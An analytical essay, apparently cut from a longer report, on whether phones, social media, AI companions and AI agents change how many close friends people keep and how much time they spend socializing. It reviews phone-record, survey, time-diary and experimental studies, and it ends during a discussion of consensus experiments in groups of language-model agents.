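If time limits how many close friends people have, quicker ways of keeping in touch should let them have more. Mobile phones and social networks are the best test so far, because they made it almost free to call or write to a friend in another city. They sped up only some parts of friendship. One message can reach ten friends at once, but talking a friend through trouble on the phone takes as long as it did before. People could therefore have used them to keep more close friends or to stay in closer touch with the same ones.

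### Phone records from 20 million people

Miritello, Lara and colleagues (2013), in *Limited communication capacity unveils strategies for human interaction*, studied the calls of about 20 million customers of one mobile phone operator from February 2009 to August 2010. They counted only pairs who had called each other, which removed telemarketers, wrong numbers and about half of all the links.

Phone records don't clearly show when a relationship has ended. Two people in contact called each other every 14 days on average, but some friends go months without a call. Researchers who compared one month with the next had concluded that 30 to 40 percent of ties disappeared. Miritello and colleagues think many of those people just hadn't called that month. They therefore studied a seven-month window, counting a tie as old if the two people had called each other in the months before it and as surviving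 if they called each other in the months after.

| Ties between phone users | Share of all ties |
|---|---|
| Existed before the window and survived it | 47.3% |
| Existed before the window and ended during it | 12.5% |
| Began during the window and survived it | 14.5% |
| Began and ended during the window | 22.2% |
| Too few calls to classify | 3.5% |

Of all ties, 59.8 percent were active at the start (the first two rows) and 61.8 percent were active at the end (the first and third rows). The number of active ties barely changed, although more than a third of all ties had begun within the seven months. The average person gained about eight ties and lost about eight. Nearly two thirds of the ties that ended had also begun during those months, so people mostly dropped recent contacts and kept old ones.

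People differed in how fast they replaced their contacts. "Social keepers," who added few ties relative to the number they had, kept 90 percent of their original ties over the seven months, while "social explorers," who added many, kept 52 percent. The number of active ties fell gradually with age.

Miritello and colleagues call the balance of gains and losses a "conservation principle" and attribute it to limited time and attention. But a person's number of friends can stay stable without such a limit. Suppose a woman makes three new friends a year and loses touch with a quarter of her friends each year. She will settle at 12 friends, because a quarter of 12 is three. If a phone helped her make six new friends a year, she would settle at 24. McPherson and colleagues describe confidants the same way, with the average number equal to the rate of gain divided by the rate of loss.

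In the phone data, the number of ties people added was roughly proportional to the number they had at any one time. This would happen if people had no limit on their ties, but also if everyone had a limit and the limits differed. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need records of the same people from before and after contact became easy. Mobile phones were already common in 2009, and the team left out text messages and calls to customers of other companies.

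The team found a similar balance in a smaller set of Facebook wall posts. Dunbar studied Facebook more directly in two British surveys published in 2016. The average respondent had about 155 Facebook friends in one survey and about 183 in the other. Respondents in one survey said they could turn to about four of these friends in a crisis and about 14 for sympathy, close to the sizes of the two innermost circles that Dunbar had found offline. He concluded that social media had not lifted the limit on friendship. The results fit that conclusion, but he surveyed people only once, so he could not compare their answers with how many close friends they had before they joined Facebook.

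### How people divide their calls

In *The persistence of social signatures in human communication*, Saramäki, Leicht and colleagues (2012) tracked 24 students for 18 months as they finished school and started university or work. They used the students' complete call records and the students' ratings of how close they felt to each person they knew. Students most often called the people they felt closest to, so the number of calls is a reasonable measure of closeness.

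For each six-month period, the team ranked each student's contacts by number of calls and calculated the share of calls to each rank. They call these shares a social signature. On average, women made 25 percent of their calls to their top contact and 48 percent to their top three, compared with 20 and 40 percent for men.

Leaving school changed whom the students called. In the second period, 41 percent of the 20 people each student called most were new, as were 29 percent of the top five. The signatures changed much less. On a distance measure that is zero when the shares are identical, a student's own signatures were 0.036 apart on average from one period to the next, and the signatures of two different students were 0.086 apart.

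The comparison with other students is necessary because ranking the contacts makes every signature slope downward, so any two will look somewhat alike. The finding is that each person's signature slopes in its own way, and continues to do so when new people join the list. *Managing Relationship Decay*, which also followed young people, some of them leaving for university, reports that newly added friends were as close as existing ones (4.88 versus 4.82 on the rating scale). So people at that age seem to replace close friends with equally close ones.

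Other researchers have found stable signatures in other media. *Multichannel social signatures and persistent features of ego networks* (2018) found them in text messages as well as calls, and in the two combined. *Long-term evolution of email networks* (2015) reports that most email users kept their signatures for three years, and extrapolates that a signature might last about eight. But most email users divided their messages fairly evenly among their contacts, while the students concentrated their calls on a few people. The way a person divides attention may therefore be stable within one medium but differ in another.

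The oldest evidence comes from letters. *Communication Now and Then* (2021) compares the correspondence of the Republic of Letters, a network of early modern European scholars, with modern emails, forum posts and phone calls. The letter writers also had individual patterns that persisted, so phones are unlikely to have created such patterns. But the scholars and the phone users are different people, so the comparison can't show what happens to one person's signature when a new medium arrives.

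### The missing confidants

Surveys of close friends date from before mobile phones. Their best-known result, a fall in the General Social Survey from about three confidants per American in 1985 to about two in 2004, is disputed.

Fischer checked the 2004 answers against other answers from the same survey. Of the people who named nobody, 80 percent said they kept in contact with at least three friends or relatives outside their home and workplace. Among married people, 22 percent named nobody in 2004, compared with 4 to 7 percent in the 1980s. In 2002, interviewers had asked people how many friends and relatives they felt close enough to discuss personal problems with. Only 5 percent said none, even though the question excluded coworkers and family at home.

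The questions asked just before may have discouraged people from naming anyone. In 2004, interviewers asked respondents which organizations they belonged to, then asked for the name, address and telephone number of one of them, and for the name and number of one of its leaders. Respondents may have learned that every name they gave would bring more questions. But people who belonged to no organization, and so weren't asked the follow-up questions, were also about four times as likely to name nobody in 2004 as in 1987. Fischer therefore suspected an additional technical error that turned about a fifth of all answers into zeros at random. The survey's staff found 41 wrongly coded cases, far fewer than such an error would have produced.

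False zeros can explain only part of the fall, because people who named at least one confidant also named fewer, an average of 3.3 in 1985 and 2.7 in 2004 by a rough calculation from Fischer's figures. McPherson and colleagues made the same objection in their reply. They estimated that 42 of the zeros in 1985 and 208 in 2004 were false. After they adjusted for these, the average number of confidants still fell by about one, and the share of people with none rose from about 6 to 10 percent.

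But tired or wary respondents would also give shorter lists, so the shorter lists don't prove that networks shrank. The strongest evidence that the count is unreliable came in 2006, when McPherson interviewed 839 of the 2004 respondents again by telephone. Their answers were closer to those of 1985 than to their own from 2004. McPherson pointed out that news coverage of the first result, the switch to telephone and the loss of some respondents could have contributed. Even so, a count that recovers most of a supposed twenty-year decline within two years is too unreliable to measure a change of one friend.

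### A doubling of close friends?

Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025), in *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, found the opposite trend in 30 combined surveys of more than 57,000 people in Europe and the United States. The average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024, according to their institute's announcement, *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (Complexity Science Hub, 2025). Most of the rise came between 2008 and 2010, as smartphones and social media spread. In their computer model of how people compare opinions, society splits into hostile groups once the average person has more than three or four close friends.

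If they are right, the number of close friends is not a constant, and easier contact nearly doubled it in a few years. The sociologists Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst dispute the increase in a 2026 letter to the journal, *More social interactions, more polarization? The evidence is not there*. Górski, Vaccario and colleagues also doubt it in *More connections, higher polarization* (2026). They argue that the growth was in weak ties, such as acquaintances, and that these ties divide people. In their data from Spanish school networks, more weak ties went with more polarization, but the data do not show how the number of friends changed over time.

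There are good reasons to doubt the doubling in close friends. Thurner told the institute that for decades studies had found an average of about two, but the General Social Survey found nearly three confidants in 1985. That survey is one of the 30 the team combined. If the team used its 2004 wave, which is one of the least reliable counts on record, that would have lowered their starting point.

The German foundation Stiftung für Zukunftsfragen, in its *Podcast, Season 3* (2024), said that the average number of close friends had fallen in recent years from seven to three. The two trends can't both hold for the same people and the same kind of friend. Their starting points, 2.2 and seven, also differ by more than a factor of three.

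### How a question changes the count

Differences that large are common even when nobody is studying a trend. The table lists four surveys that asked people to name those close to them.

| Who answered | What interviewers or questionnaires asked for | Average names |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 57 to 85, General Social Survey, 2004 | People they discussed important matters with in the past six months, asked near the end | 2.1 |
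| Americans aged 57 to 85, another survey | A similar question about the past 12 months, asked first | 3.6 |
| Older Europeans | People they most often discussed important things with in the past 12 months, up to seven names | 2.4 (men), 2.8 (women) |
| American panel | People they discuss important issues with, and people they spend free time with | 4.4 |

The first two rows come from Fischer's comparison. The two surveys covered the same ages and used nearly the same question, but the one that began with that question got 70 percent more names. The European figures come from *Social ties in old age*, and the last row from *Egocentric Social Network Structure, Health, and Pro-Social Behaviors*.

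Only 2.2 of the panel's 4.4 contacts were friends. The rest were spouses, siblings, coworkers and neighbors. Comparing a count of friends from one survey with a count of close contacts from another could therefore make the number of friends appear to double even if nobody had made a new one.

The same can happen when researchers pool many surveys. Suppose one kind of question always gets two names and another always gets four. If 90 percent of respondents in 2000 answered the first kind and 90 percent in 2024 answered the second, the average would rise from 2.2 to 3.8, close to the rise that Thurner and colleagues report. If the two years were reversed, the average would fall by the same amount. To rule this out, they would have to show that the average also rose within surveys that kept the same question.

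The claim that Americans are in a "friendship recession" has the same weakness. In 1990, Gallup found that fewer than a third of Americans had three or fewer close friends, and in 2021 the American Survey Center found that about half did. In *The Myth of the Loneliness Epidemic*, Fischer points out that the 2021 question told people to think "only about friends you are close to". It also came after 34 questions about friendship, including one about when the respondent had last received emotional support from a friend. Many people would have had a stricter idea of a close friend after those questions than Gallup's respondents, who heard only a few everyday questions first.

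Online surveys add another problem. As the blog post *friendship recession part 2* (2025) explains, people who regularly answer surveys for money learn that reporting no friends gets them fewer follow-up questions, which tempts them to report none. *The American Friendship Project* reduced this temptation by telling people who named nobody that they would get other questions that took about as long.

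The blog post also reports a decline that is harder to explain. Between 2003 and 2019, the share of people who said they had two or fewer "true friends" rose from 16 to 27 percent, and the share who said they had about ten or more fell from 27 to 19 percent.

In contrast, the best-matched comparison, from *The Persistence of Cross Cutting Discussion in a Politicized Public Sphere* (Mutz, 2025), found that Americans discussed politics with more people in 2020 than in 1996. It used two almost identical surveys, each taken before that year's election, so the election season can't explain the difference. But people may have started talking about politics with friends they already had, so the result does not show that they had more friends.

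### The number or the shares?

Fischer's own review of surveys from 1970 to 2010 is the best evidence on whether cheap calls and messages gave people more friends. He compared answers only when the same organization had asked the same question. The share of Americans without friends and the median number of friends probably did not change, while people communicated with their friends more. On this evidence, people used cheap calls and messages to stay in closer touch with about the same number of friends.

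For the 2010s, Fischer sees signs of a real drop in the number of friends or in the time spent with them, mostly among unmarried young adults. He doubts that smartphones caused it, because people mainly use them to reach friends they also see in person. He suggests that young adults who live with their parents on a limited budget may find it harder to see friends.

Forecasts can therefore reasonably treat the number of close ties in a population as constant, but only approximately. Most counts of confidants fall between 2 and 4.5, and the wording of the question can move a count across that entire range. A forecaster can safely predict that the average American will not have 20 confidants in ten years, but nobody could reliably check a prediction that the number will rise from three to four.

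The way people divide their attention among their contacts is the stronger candidate for a constant. Researchers measure it from records of calls and messages, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or definition of a friend. They have found the pattern in several media, and it persisted when many of the contacts changed. But it describes individuals, not populations, and nobody has tracked it through the arrival of a new technology.

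A stable signature also allows a more specific prediction than a stable number of friends does. Suppose a student makes 100 calls in six months, then gains a new friend who becomes their second most important contact. The numbers are invented, except that the shares for the top three contacts match the average for the women in Saramäki's study.

| Calls in six months | Before | After, if the signature stays the same | After, if everyone loses the same percentage |
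|---|---|---|---|
| New friend | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Closest friend | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| Second | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Third | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Fourth | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Fifth | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 38 | 33 | 33 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 |

If the signature is stable, the closest friend still gets as many calls as before, and everyone ranked below the newcomer moves down one place. If the new friend had ranked first, the old closest friend would have dropped from 25 calls to 13. Closest friends often lose the top rank, at least at that age. Only 42 percent of the students' top-ranked contacts kept their rank in the half-year after school ended.

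Both forecasts in the table assume that the student makes no more calls than before. The signature consists only of shares, so it would be the same if the student made 200 calls, and then nobody would have to receive fewer. A forecaster who wants to know whether a new relationship takes time from old ones needs a separate estimate of total contact, which, by Fischer's account, grew as keeping in touch became easier.

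## Time spent with other people, and AI companions

The average number of close friends has probably changed little over the decades, but people spend less time with them. Americans socialized for about 45 minutes a day twenty years ago and 35 minutes in 2025, according to Pandey's *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*. Among people aged 15 to 24, the time fell from an hour to 35 minutes. A forecast made twenty years ago that held socializing time fixed would now be too high by more than a quarter for the whole population and by about 70 percent for that age group.

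AI companions cannot explain most of this decline, because the average was already down to 41 minutes in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT came out. Pandey lists other possible causes, including smartphones, remote work, bigger homes with bigger televisions, food delivery, and the closing of cafés, libraries and churches. All are plausible, but time diaries record what people did, not why, so they can't show which causes mattered most.

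### What counts as socializing

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts face-to-face conversation and hosting or attending social events as socializing, but only when they are the person's main activity. Phone calls, texts and video calls go into a separate category with mail and e-mail, which takes 11 minutes a day. Dinner with friends counts as eating, a tennis match as sport, and watching television with a spouse as television. People therefore spend much more time in company than the 35 minutes recorded as socializing, and that figure could fall without people being alone more, for example if friends started to meet over meals instead of drinks at home.

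The share of people who socialize on an average day fell from 38 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2025. Dividing the average minutes for everyone by these shares gives about 108 minutes for each person who socialized in 2015 and 115 in 2025. Over this decade at least, people socialized on fewer days, but the time they spent socializing on the days they did was much steadier than the average for everyone.

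### Do people want fifteen friends?

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "something like 15". He expected people to use AI for some of the connection they lack. He thought it would "probably not" replace meeting in person, because physical company is better when people can have it.

This forecast assumes that people have about three friends and want about fifteen, and that AI fills the gap of twelve. Both numbers are weak. Pixel Envy's *Meta's A.I. Television* matches the first to a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, an American think tank, which is the survey behind the "friendship recession". Questions earlier in the survey probably made people strict about who counted as a close friend. About half of respondents reported three or fewer, so the median is about three,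 but the average is higher because some people have ten or more.

Zuckerberg gave no source for the figure of fifteen. Fifteen is also the size of Dunbar's circle of best friends, which includes family and which Dunbar says most people have already filled. Some of the gap may therefore come from comparing a strict definition of a friend with a loose one.

He also said that people stop wanting more friends when they become too busy for them. That limit may apply well before fifteen friends, even with AI companions that are always available, because the user's time is still limited. At 25 minutes per contact, the length used earlier for Dunbar's circles, twelve more friends would take about 10 minutes a day if a person contacted each of them once a month, and 43 minutes a day at once a week. Weekly contact would therefore take more time than Americans now spend on all their socializing.

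So there are two rival predictions. If people have a real unmet demand for company, AI companions will add to it. Users will chat at times when they would otherwise have watched television or scrolled, and will see their friends as often as before. Researchers call this social compensation. The other possibility is social displacement, in which time and attention for the AI come out of time and attention for people. Justin McLeod, who was head of the dating app Hinge in 2025, takes this side. Fortune (2025) reports that he compared AI friends to fatty food. (Meta and Hinge both have a commercial interest in the answer.)

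Measuring loneliness alone cannot settle the question, because under either prediction a person who sees friends less often but chats with an AI every night might feel less lonely for a while. The predictions differ on what happens to contact with other people.

### How many people have an AI companion?

The share of people who use AI companions ranges from a few percent to most of a population, depending on what counts as companion use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey that Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published in November. About 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries answered online. A third had used AI as a companion, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 82 percent had used it to look something up.

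Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which the university announced in September, puts 27 percent of American adult internet users among AI companion users. The polling firm YouGov drew a sample of 4,031 adults in May, of whom 1,000 qualified and answered the full questionnaire. The question was "Which ways have you used AI in the past 6 months?", and anybody who ticked at least one of seven uses qualified:

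- entertainment
- sharing thoughts and experiences
- advice on personal matters
- discussing feelings
- company when lonely
- roleplay
- romantic chat

Of those who counted as AI companion users, 66 percent had used AI for entertainment, by far the most common use. The definition therefore includes someone who asked ChatGPT for a funny poem in March. Only 20 percent had turned to AI when lonely and 9 percent had used it for romantic chat, or about 5 and 2 percent of online adults.

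Two other surveys show how much the definition matters. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* covers American teenagers, and Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* covers 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married.

| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American teenagers | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| American teenagers | Used one for social interaction or relationships | about 33% |
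| People aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Used AI as a companion | 33% |
| American adults online | Any of Elon's seven uses in six months | 27% |
| Americans aged 18 to 30 with a partner | Chat with an AI romantic companion | about 14% |
| American adults online | Used AI when lonely in six months | about 5% |

Even within one survey, the wording matters. When asked directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31 percent of Elon's companion users said yes. When another question let them describe AI as just a tool, mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, or something like a friend or confidante, only 17 percent chose the last (Rainie and Husser 2026, detailed tables).

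Counting the users of particular apps would not solve the problem. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, an app marketed as a companion, and interviewed 30 people. Some used Replika as a writing assistant, and some used ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

Most AI companion users in the Gallup survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93 percent of all respondents had one, and 33 percent used a companion. Even if everyone without such a friendship was a user, at least 26 of that 33 percent had one. Gallup found that companion users were lonelier than non-users, though it could not tell whether loneliness came first. Among Elon's companion users, 29 percent of the least sociable had turned to AI when lonely, compared with 15 percent of the most sociable. Elon counts 36 percent of adults under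 30 and 38 percent of those aged 30 to 49 as companion users, but only 14 percent of those over 65.

### Two weeks without AI

The strongest evidence on contact with people comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The experiment randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, 306 of them for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. Participants answered a loneliness questionnaire before the break and four times during the two weeks. On most days, they also reported how many people they had interacted with and how long they had socialized and worked.

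Few of these people used ChatGPT mainly for companionship. When asked what they used it for most often, 84 percent named productivity, and only 3.2 percent of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

The table shows how much more the fourteen-day group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differed from each other at the start. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the longer break had no effect.

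| Outcome | Difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Frequency of in-person interaction | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Daily interactions with others | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socializing | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 | 0.016 |

The effect on loneliness is small. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations would move a person ranked 50th of 100 people by loneliness to about 46th. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95 percent interval from almost zero to about 0.19. The average rise in time spent socializing over the two weeks could be due to chance, but the gap between the groups widened day by day, and that trend was very unlikely to be due to chance. Mood and general well-being did not change measurably.

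Afterwards, 42 percent of the answers from the fourteen-day group described better social interactions, about as many described little or no change, and 9 percent described worse or mixed ones. About 8 percent of the answers mentioned asking people for help that participants would otherwise have asked AI for, such as a recipe from a relative or ideas from a colleague. A similar share mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

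Habit seems to matter more than daily minutes of AI use. People who spent longer on AI each day did not gain the most from stopping, as they should have if AI had only used up their time. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did gain more, which fits the idea that users gradually stop asking other people things. A two-minute question to a chatbot can replace a ten-minute conversation with a colleague, so a forecaster who only added up the minutes of AI use would miss most of the lost conversation.

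These results call for caution for several reasons. Only 74 percent of the one-day group completed the last survey of the two weeks, compared with 86 percent of the fourteen-day group, probably because the longer break paid $80 and the shorter one less than $6. Zhao and colleagues reweighted the data and got similar results, but reweighting corrects only for measured differences. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who spent two weeks without AI may have expected to feel more connected and answered accordingly. Only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week could take part, which may have excluded those who rely on it most. But about a fifth of those who finished the longer break had used AI during it, so a complete break might have had a larger effect.

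### Character.AI users

Evidence about people who do want company from AI is weaker, because they chose it themselves rather than being assigned to it. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Of these, 237 also shared their chats, about 465,000 messages in all.

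Twelve percent gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but 51 percent described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". People with smaller circles of friends and family were more likely to name companionship as their main reason, by about three percentage points for each standard deviation of network size. This supports the idea that some people use AI to make up for a lack of company.

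AI companionship does not seem to have made up for missing friends. People who used the service mainly for companionship reported well-being about half a standard deviation lower than other users, and the gap was wider among those who used it intensively or told it a great deal about themselves. Heavier use in general was associated with higher well-being. If AI companions replaced missing friends, having a small social network should have lowered well-being less among companionship users than among others, but there was no sign of that.

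The half standard deviation is about five times the effect on loneliness in Zhao's experiment, but it is a difference between people that AI companions may not have caused. Unhappy people may seek out AI companions, and events such as illness or a breakup could both make people unhappy and lead them to use AI companions.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Character.AI users again after about a year. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The people who were most engaged with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The correlations are weak. By a rough calculation, engagement with chatbots accounts for 2 to 3 percent of the variation in time spent with others in person.

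Only the second survey, a year after the first, included a question about in-person time, so the data cannot show whether people saw less of others after they took up an AI companion or already had little company. The sample also changed between surveys. Most of the people who dropped out had left the recruitment platform, but people with lower well-being were more likely to return and heavy users were less likely to.

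Zhao's experiment and both Character.AI studies come from largely the same Stanford group, so they don't independently confirm one another. One member, Robert Kraut, has also seen an early result of this kind weaken. He and his colleagues reported in *Internet Paradox* (1998) that people new to the internet became lonelier and less involved with others. *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reported that most of the harm had disappeared when they returned to the same people about three years later.

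### Studies that found relief

Other researchers have found that AI companions make people less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), Julian De Freitas and colleagues measured people's loneliness before and after they chatted with an AI companion. A chat helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching online videos, and it kept helping over a week of daily use. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika, and 3 percent said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, but stopping suicidal thoughts in even a small share of users could matter a lot.

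In the largest trial that gave people a chatbot, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. Heavier users were lonelier and socialized less by the end. But participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum, so lonely people may have used it more. Since everyone had a chatbot, the trial also could not show how they would have felt without one.

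A chat can relieve loneliness for an hour even if regular chatting worsens it over a month. Suppose a woman rates her loneliness at 6 out of 10 on most evenings, and a chat lowers it to 5 for an hour. If the chats also lead her to see her friends a little less, her usual evening rating might rise to 6.5. A researcher who measures her before and after each chat will still record a real benefit every time. To detect the rise, the researcher must compare people who chat with people who don't over weeks or months. De Freitas's one-week study is short for that, and the Character.AI studies are long enough but have no random assignment.

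The experiments so far don't suggest a large average effect in either direction. Zhao and colleagues note that other studies of a similar length also found little change in well-being. The effects could be larger for people with few friends, but most of these studies were too small or too selective to examine that group separately.

### Where the minutes come from

The adoption surveys measure how many people use AI companions but not for how long, so a forecaster has to assume the time spent. If a quarter of adults spent 30 minutes a day with an AI companion, the average across all adults would be 7.5 minutes a day. The table shows three ways the average American could take those minutes from other leisure. "Screens" means television, games and leisure computer use.

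| Minutes a day | 2025 | All from screens | All leisure gives way in proportion | All from socializing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens, without AI companions | 194 | 186.5 | 189.3 | 194 |
| Socializing | 35 | 35 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| Other leisure | 81 | 81 | 79 | 81 |
| AI companions | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Total leisure | 310 | 310 | 310 | 310 |

If time with AI companions replaces other screen time, that screen time falls by 4 percent and people see friends as much as before. The official statistics might not show any change, because the survey would probably classify typing to a chatbot as leisure computer use. If time with AI companions replaces time with other people, socializing falls by 21 percent, three quarters of the drop over the past twenty years.

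The last column is extreme, though. A typical person socializes on about two days a week, for nearly two hours each time. To free 30 minutes a day, or three and a half hours a week, a user would have to give up almost all of that time. Some isolated people might do that, but a quarter of the population is unlikely to. People also chat with AI when no friend is around. In the Gallup survey, six in ten young people said they often or always scroll when lonely, so an AI companion could easily take time from scrolling instead of from friends. In the Elon survey, 39 percent of companion users had used AI when bored or while doing something else, such as driving or cooking. Using AI during another task takes no time from any main activity.

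The table also leaves out the effect on users' friends. When a user skips an evening with someone, that person loses the company too, as Zhang and colleagues point out. If all the lost time came from visits with people who don't use AI companions, and these people found no other company, they would lose as many minutes as the users did. The average would then fall by 15 minutes instead of 7.5, to 20 minutes. In a larger group the others would probably meet anyway, so the loss would be smaller.

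Zhao's experiment makes it hard to believe that none of the time spent with AI comes out of time with people, but it does not show what share does. If, as a guess, a quarter of AI time displaces socializing, the average would fall by about 2 minutes, or by up to 4 counting the time that users' friends lose. The trend of the last ten years, continued to 2035, would lower it by another 6 minutes even without AI. At this level of use, a forecaster who held socializing fixed at 35 minutes and added an effect of AI companions would make a larger error by ignoring the trend than by misjudging the effect.

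The effect would be larger if use grew. If half of all adults spent two hours a day with an AI companion, the average across all adults would be an hour. If the same quarter of that time replaced time with people, socializing would fall by 15 minutes, to 20 minutes a day. This estimate leaves out the effect on users' friends and the existing trend in socializing.

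## AI agents and the limits of human attention and group size

AI companions take up their users' time, but AI agents can work while their users do something else. Agents might therefore free people from limits on attention and group size that phones and social media left in place. The limits might instead shift, for example to the time people need to check what their agents have done. The evidence covers groups made up only of agents, agents that socialize for their owners, agents in groups of people, and people who direct several agents at once.

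### How many copies of a model can agree?

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, looked for something like Dunbar's number in groups of AI agents: the largest size at which a group could still reach agreement unaided. All the agents in a group ran on the same language model.

1. Each agent starts with one of two opinions. The opinions are meaningless letters such as "k" and "z", and half the group starts with each.
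2. A program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the others under random names with their current opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support.
3. The program repeats step 2 until everyone agrees or each agent has had about ten turns.

Groups of 50 agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed in all 20 trials, while groups running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

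The team then measured how strongly each model follows a majority. Let m be the lead of one opinion, meaning its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent picks that opinion is roughly

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2βm))

The number β is the majority force. When β is zero, the agent picks at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably the agent sides with the majority. The table gives the formula's results for four values.

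| Majority force β | Chance of siding with a 60–40 majority | Chance of breaking with a unanimous group | Largest group likely to agree fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 27% | 3 |
| 1 | 60% | 12% | 7 |
| 2 | 69% | 1.8% | 55 |
| 3.5 | 80% | 0.09% | 1,100 |

A 60–40 majority shrinks if β is below 1, because fewer than 60 percent of the next choices go to it, and grows if β is above 1. A β above 1 isn't enough to guarantee full agreement, which also depends on group size. With a β of 2, a group of 50 that has nearly agreed has about one dissenter at a time and often none, but a group of 1,000 has about 18 and almost always at least one. The last column gives the group size at which one dissenter is expected, e^(2β), which matches the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive.

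Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet. Each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the others, but heat disrupts this. Above a critical temperature the atoms point both ways at random, and below it most of them line up. The majority force β corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so a model with a high β behaves like a cold magnet.

For most models, β fell as the group grew, while the β needed for full agreement rose. The two met at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. De Marzo and colleagues write that some models can coordinate in groups "in the thousands", but this extrapolates beyond their largest test.

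### Later results

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones seem to have no such limit. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement and found that β did not decline for Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 or a DeepSeek model. It did decline for GPT-4o, but not when Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt.

Itkin concludes that the limit comes from reading a long list, not from anything social. That is only partly convincing, because GPT-4o also showed no decline when asked which opinion was more common. It could apparently find the majority, but followed it less reliably when asked which opinion it wanted to support. Either way, the limit is a weak basis for a forecast because it disappears when a programmer adds one sentence.

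Itkin's "no limit" also requires only that β stay above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority but not necessarily for full agreement. At DeepSeek's β of about 1.9, about 97 percent of a very large group would hold the same opinion by the formula, but only groups of up to about 45 would be likely to agree fully.

Groups of AI agents agree less often when the task is harder than choosing between two letters. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), each agent received a number between 0 and 50, and the group had 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number. The groups succeeded in 41.6 percent of 600 runs, and the rate fell from 46.6 percent with 4 agents to 33.3 percent with 16. Most failed groups ran out of time. The study used two small models. The larger one succeeded in 67.4 percent of runs and the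 smaller in 15.8 percent, so stronger models would probably do better still.

Larger groups also had a drawback in a test where agents had to pass each other information to finish tasks. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that doubling the group to 20 agents increased the number of tasks most models finished but lowered nearly every model's efficiency. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent and o3-mini's from 95.4 to 46.8 percent.

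The size of a group can also change which option it settles on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), groups of copies of the same language model had to agree on one of two words. The winner became more predictable as the group grew, until the same word won every time. This happened with two agents for one model and pair of words, but for another, chance still affected the result at around 10,000 agents. In one case, a single copy preferred one word and groups of six or more settled on the other, so testing one agent is not enough to predict what a large group will do.

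Nearly all these experiments let every agent interact with every other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) instead studies networks where agents interact with only some of the others, and finds that well-connected agents reach agreement earlier and spread it to the rest. The largest group that can agree therefore probably depends on how the agents are connected.

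### Why this is not Dunbar's number for machines

De Marzo and colleagues plot models on a curve that relates their scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test to the size of group that can agree. They place humans on the same curve, with a group limit of about 200. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review that Garcia co-wrote, repeats the analogy.

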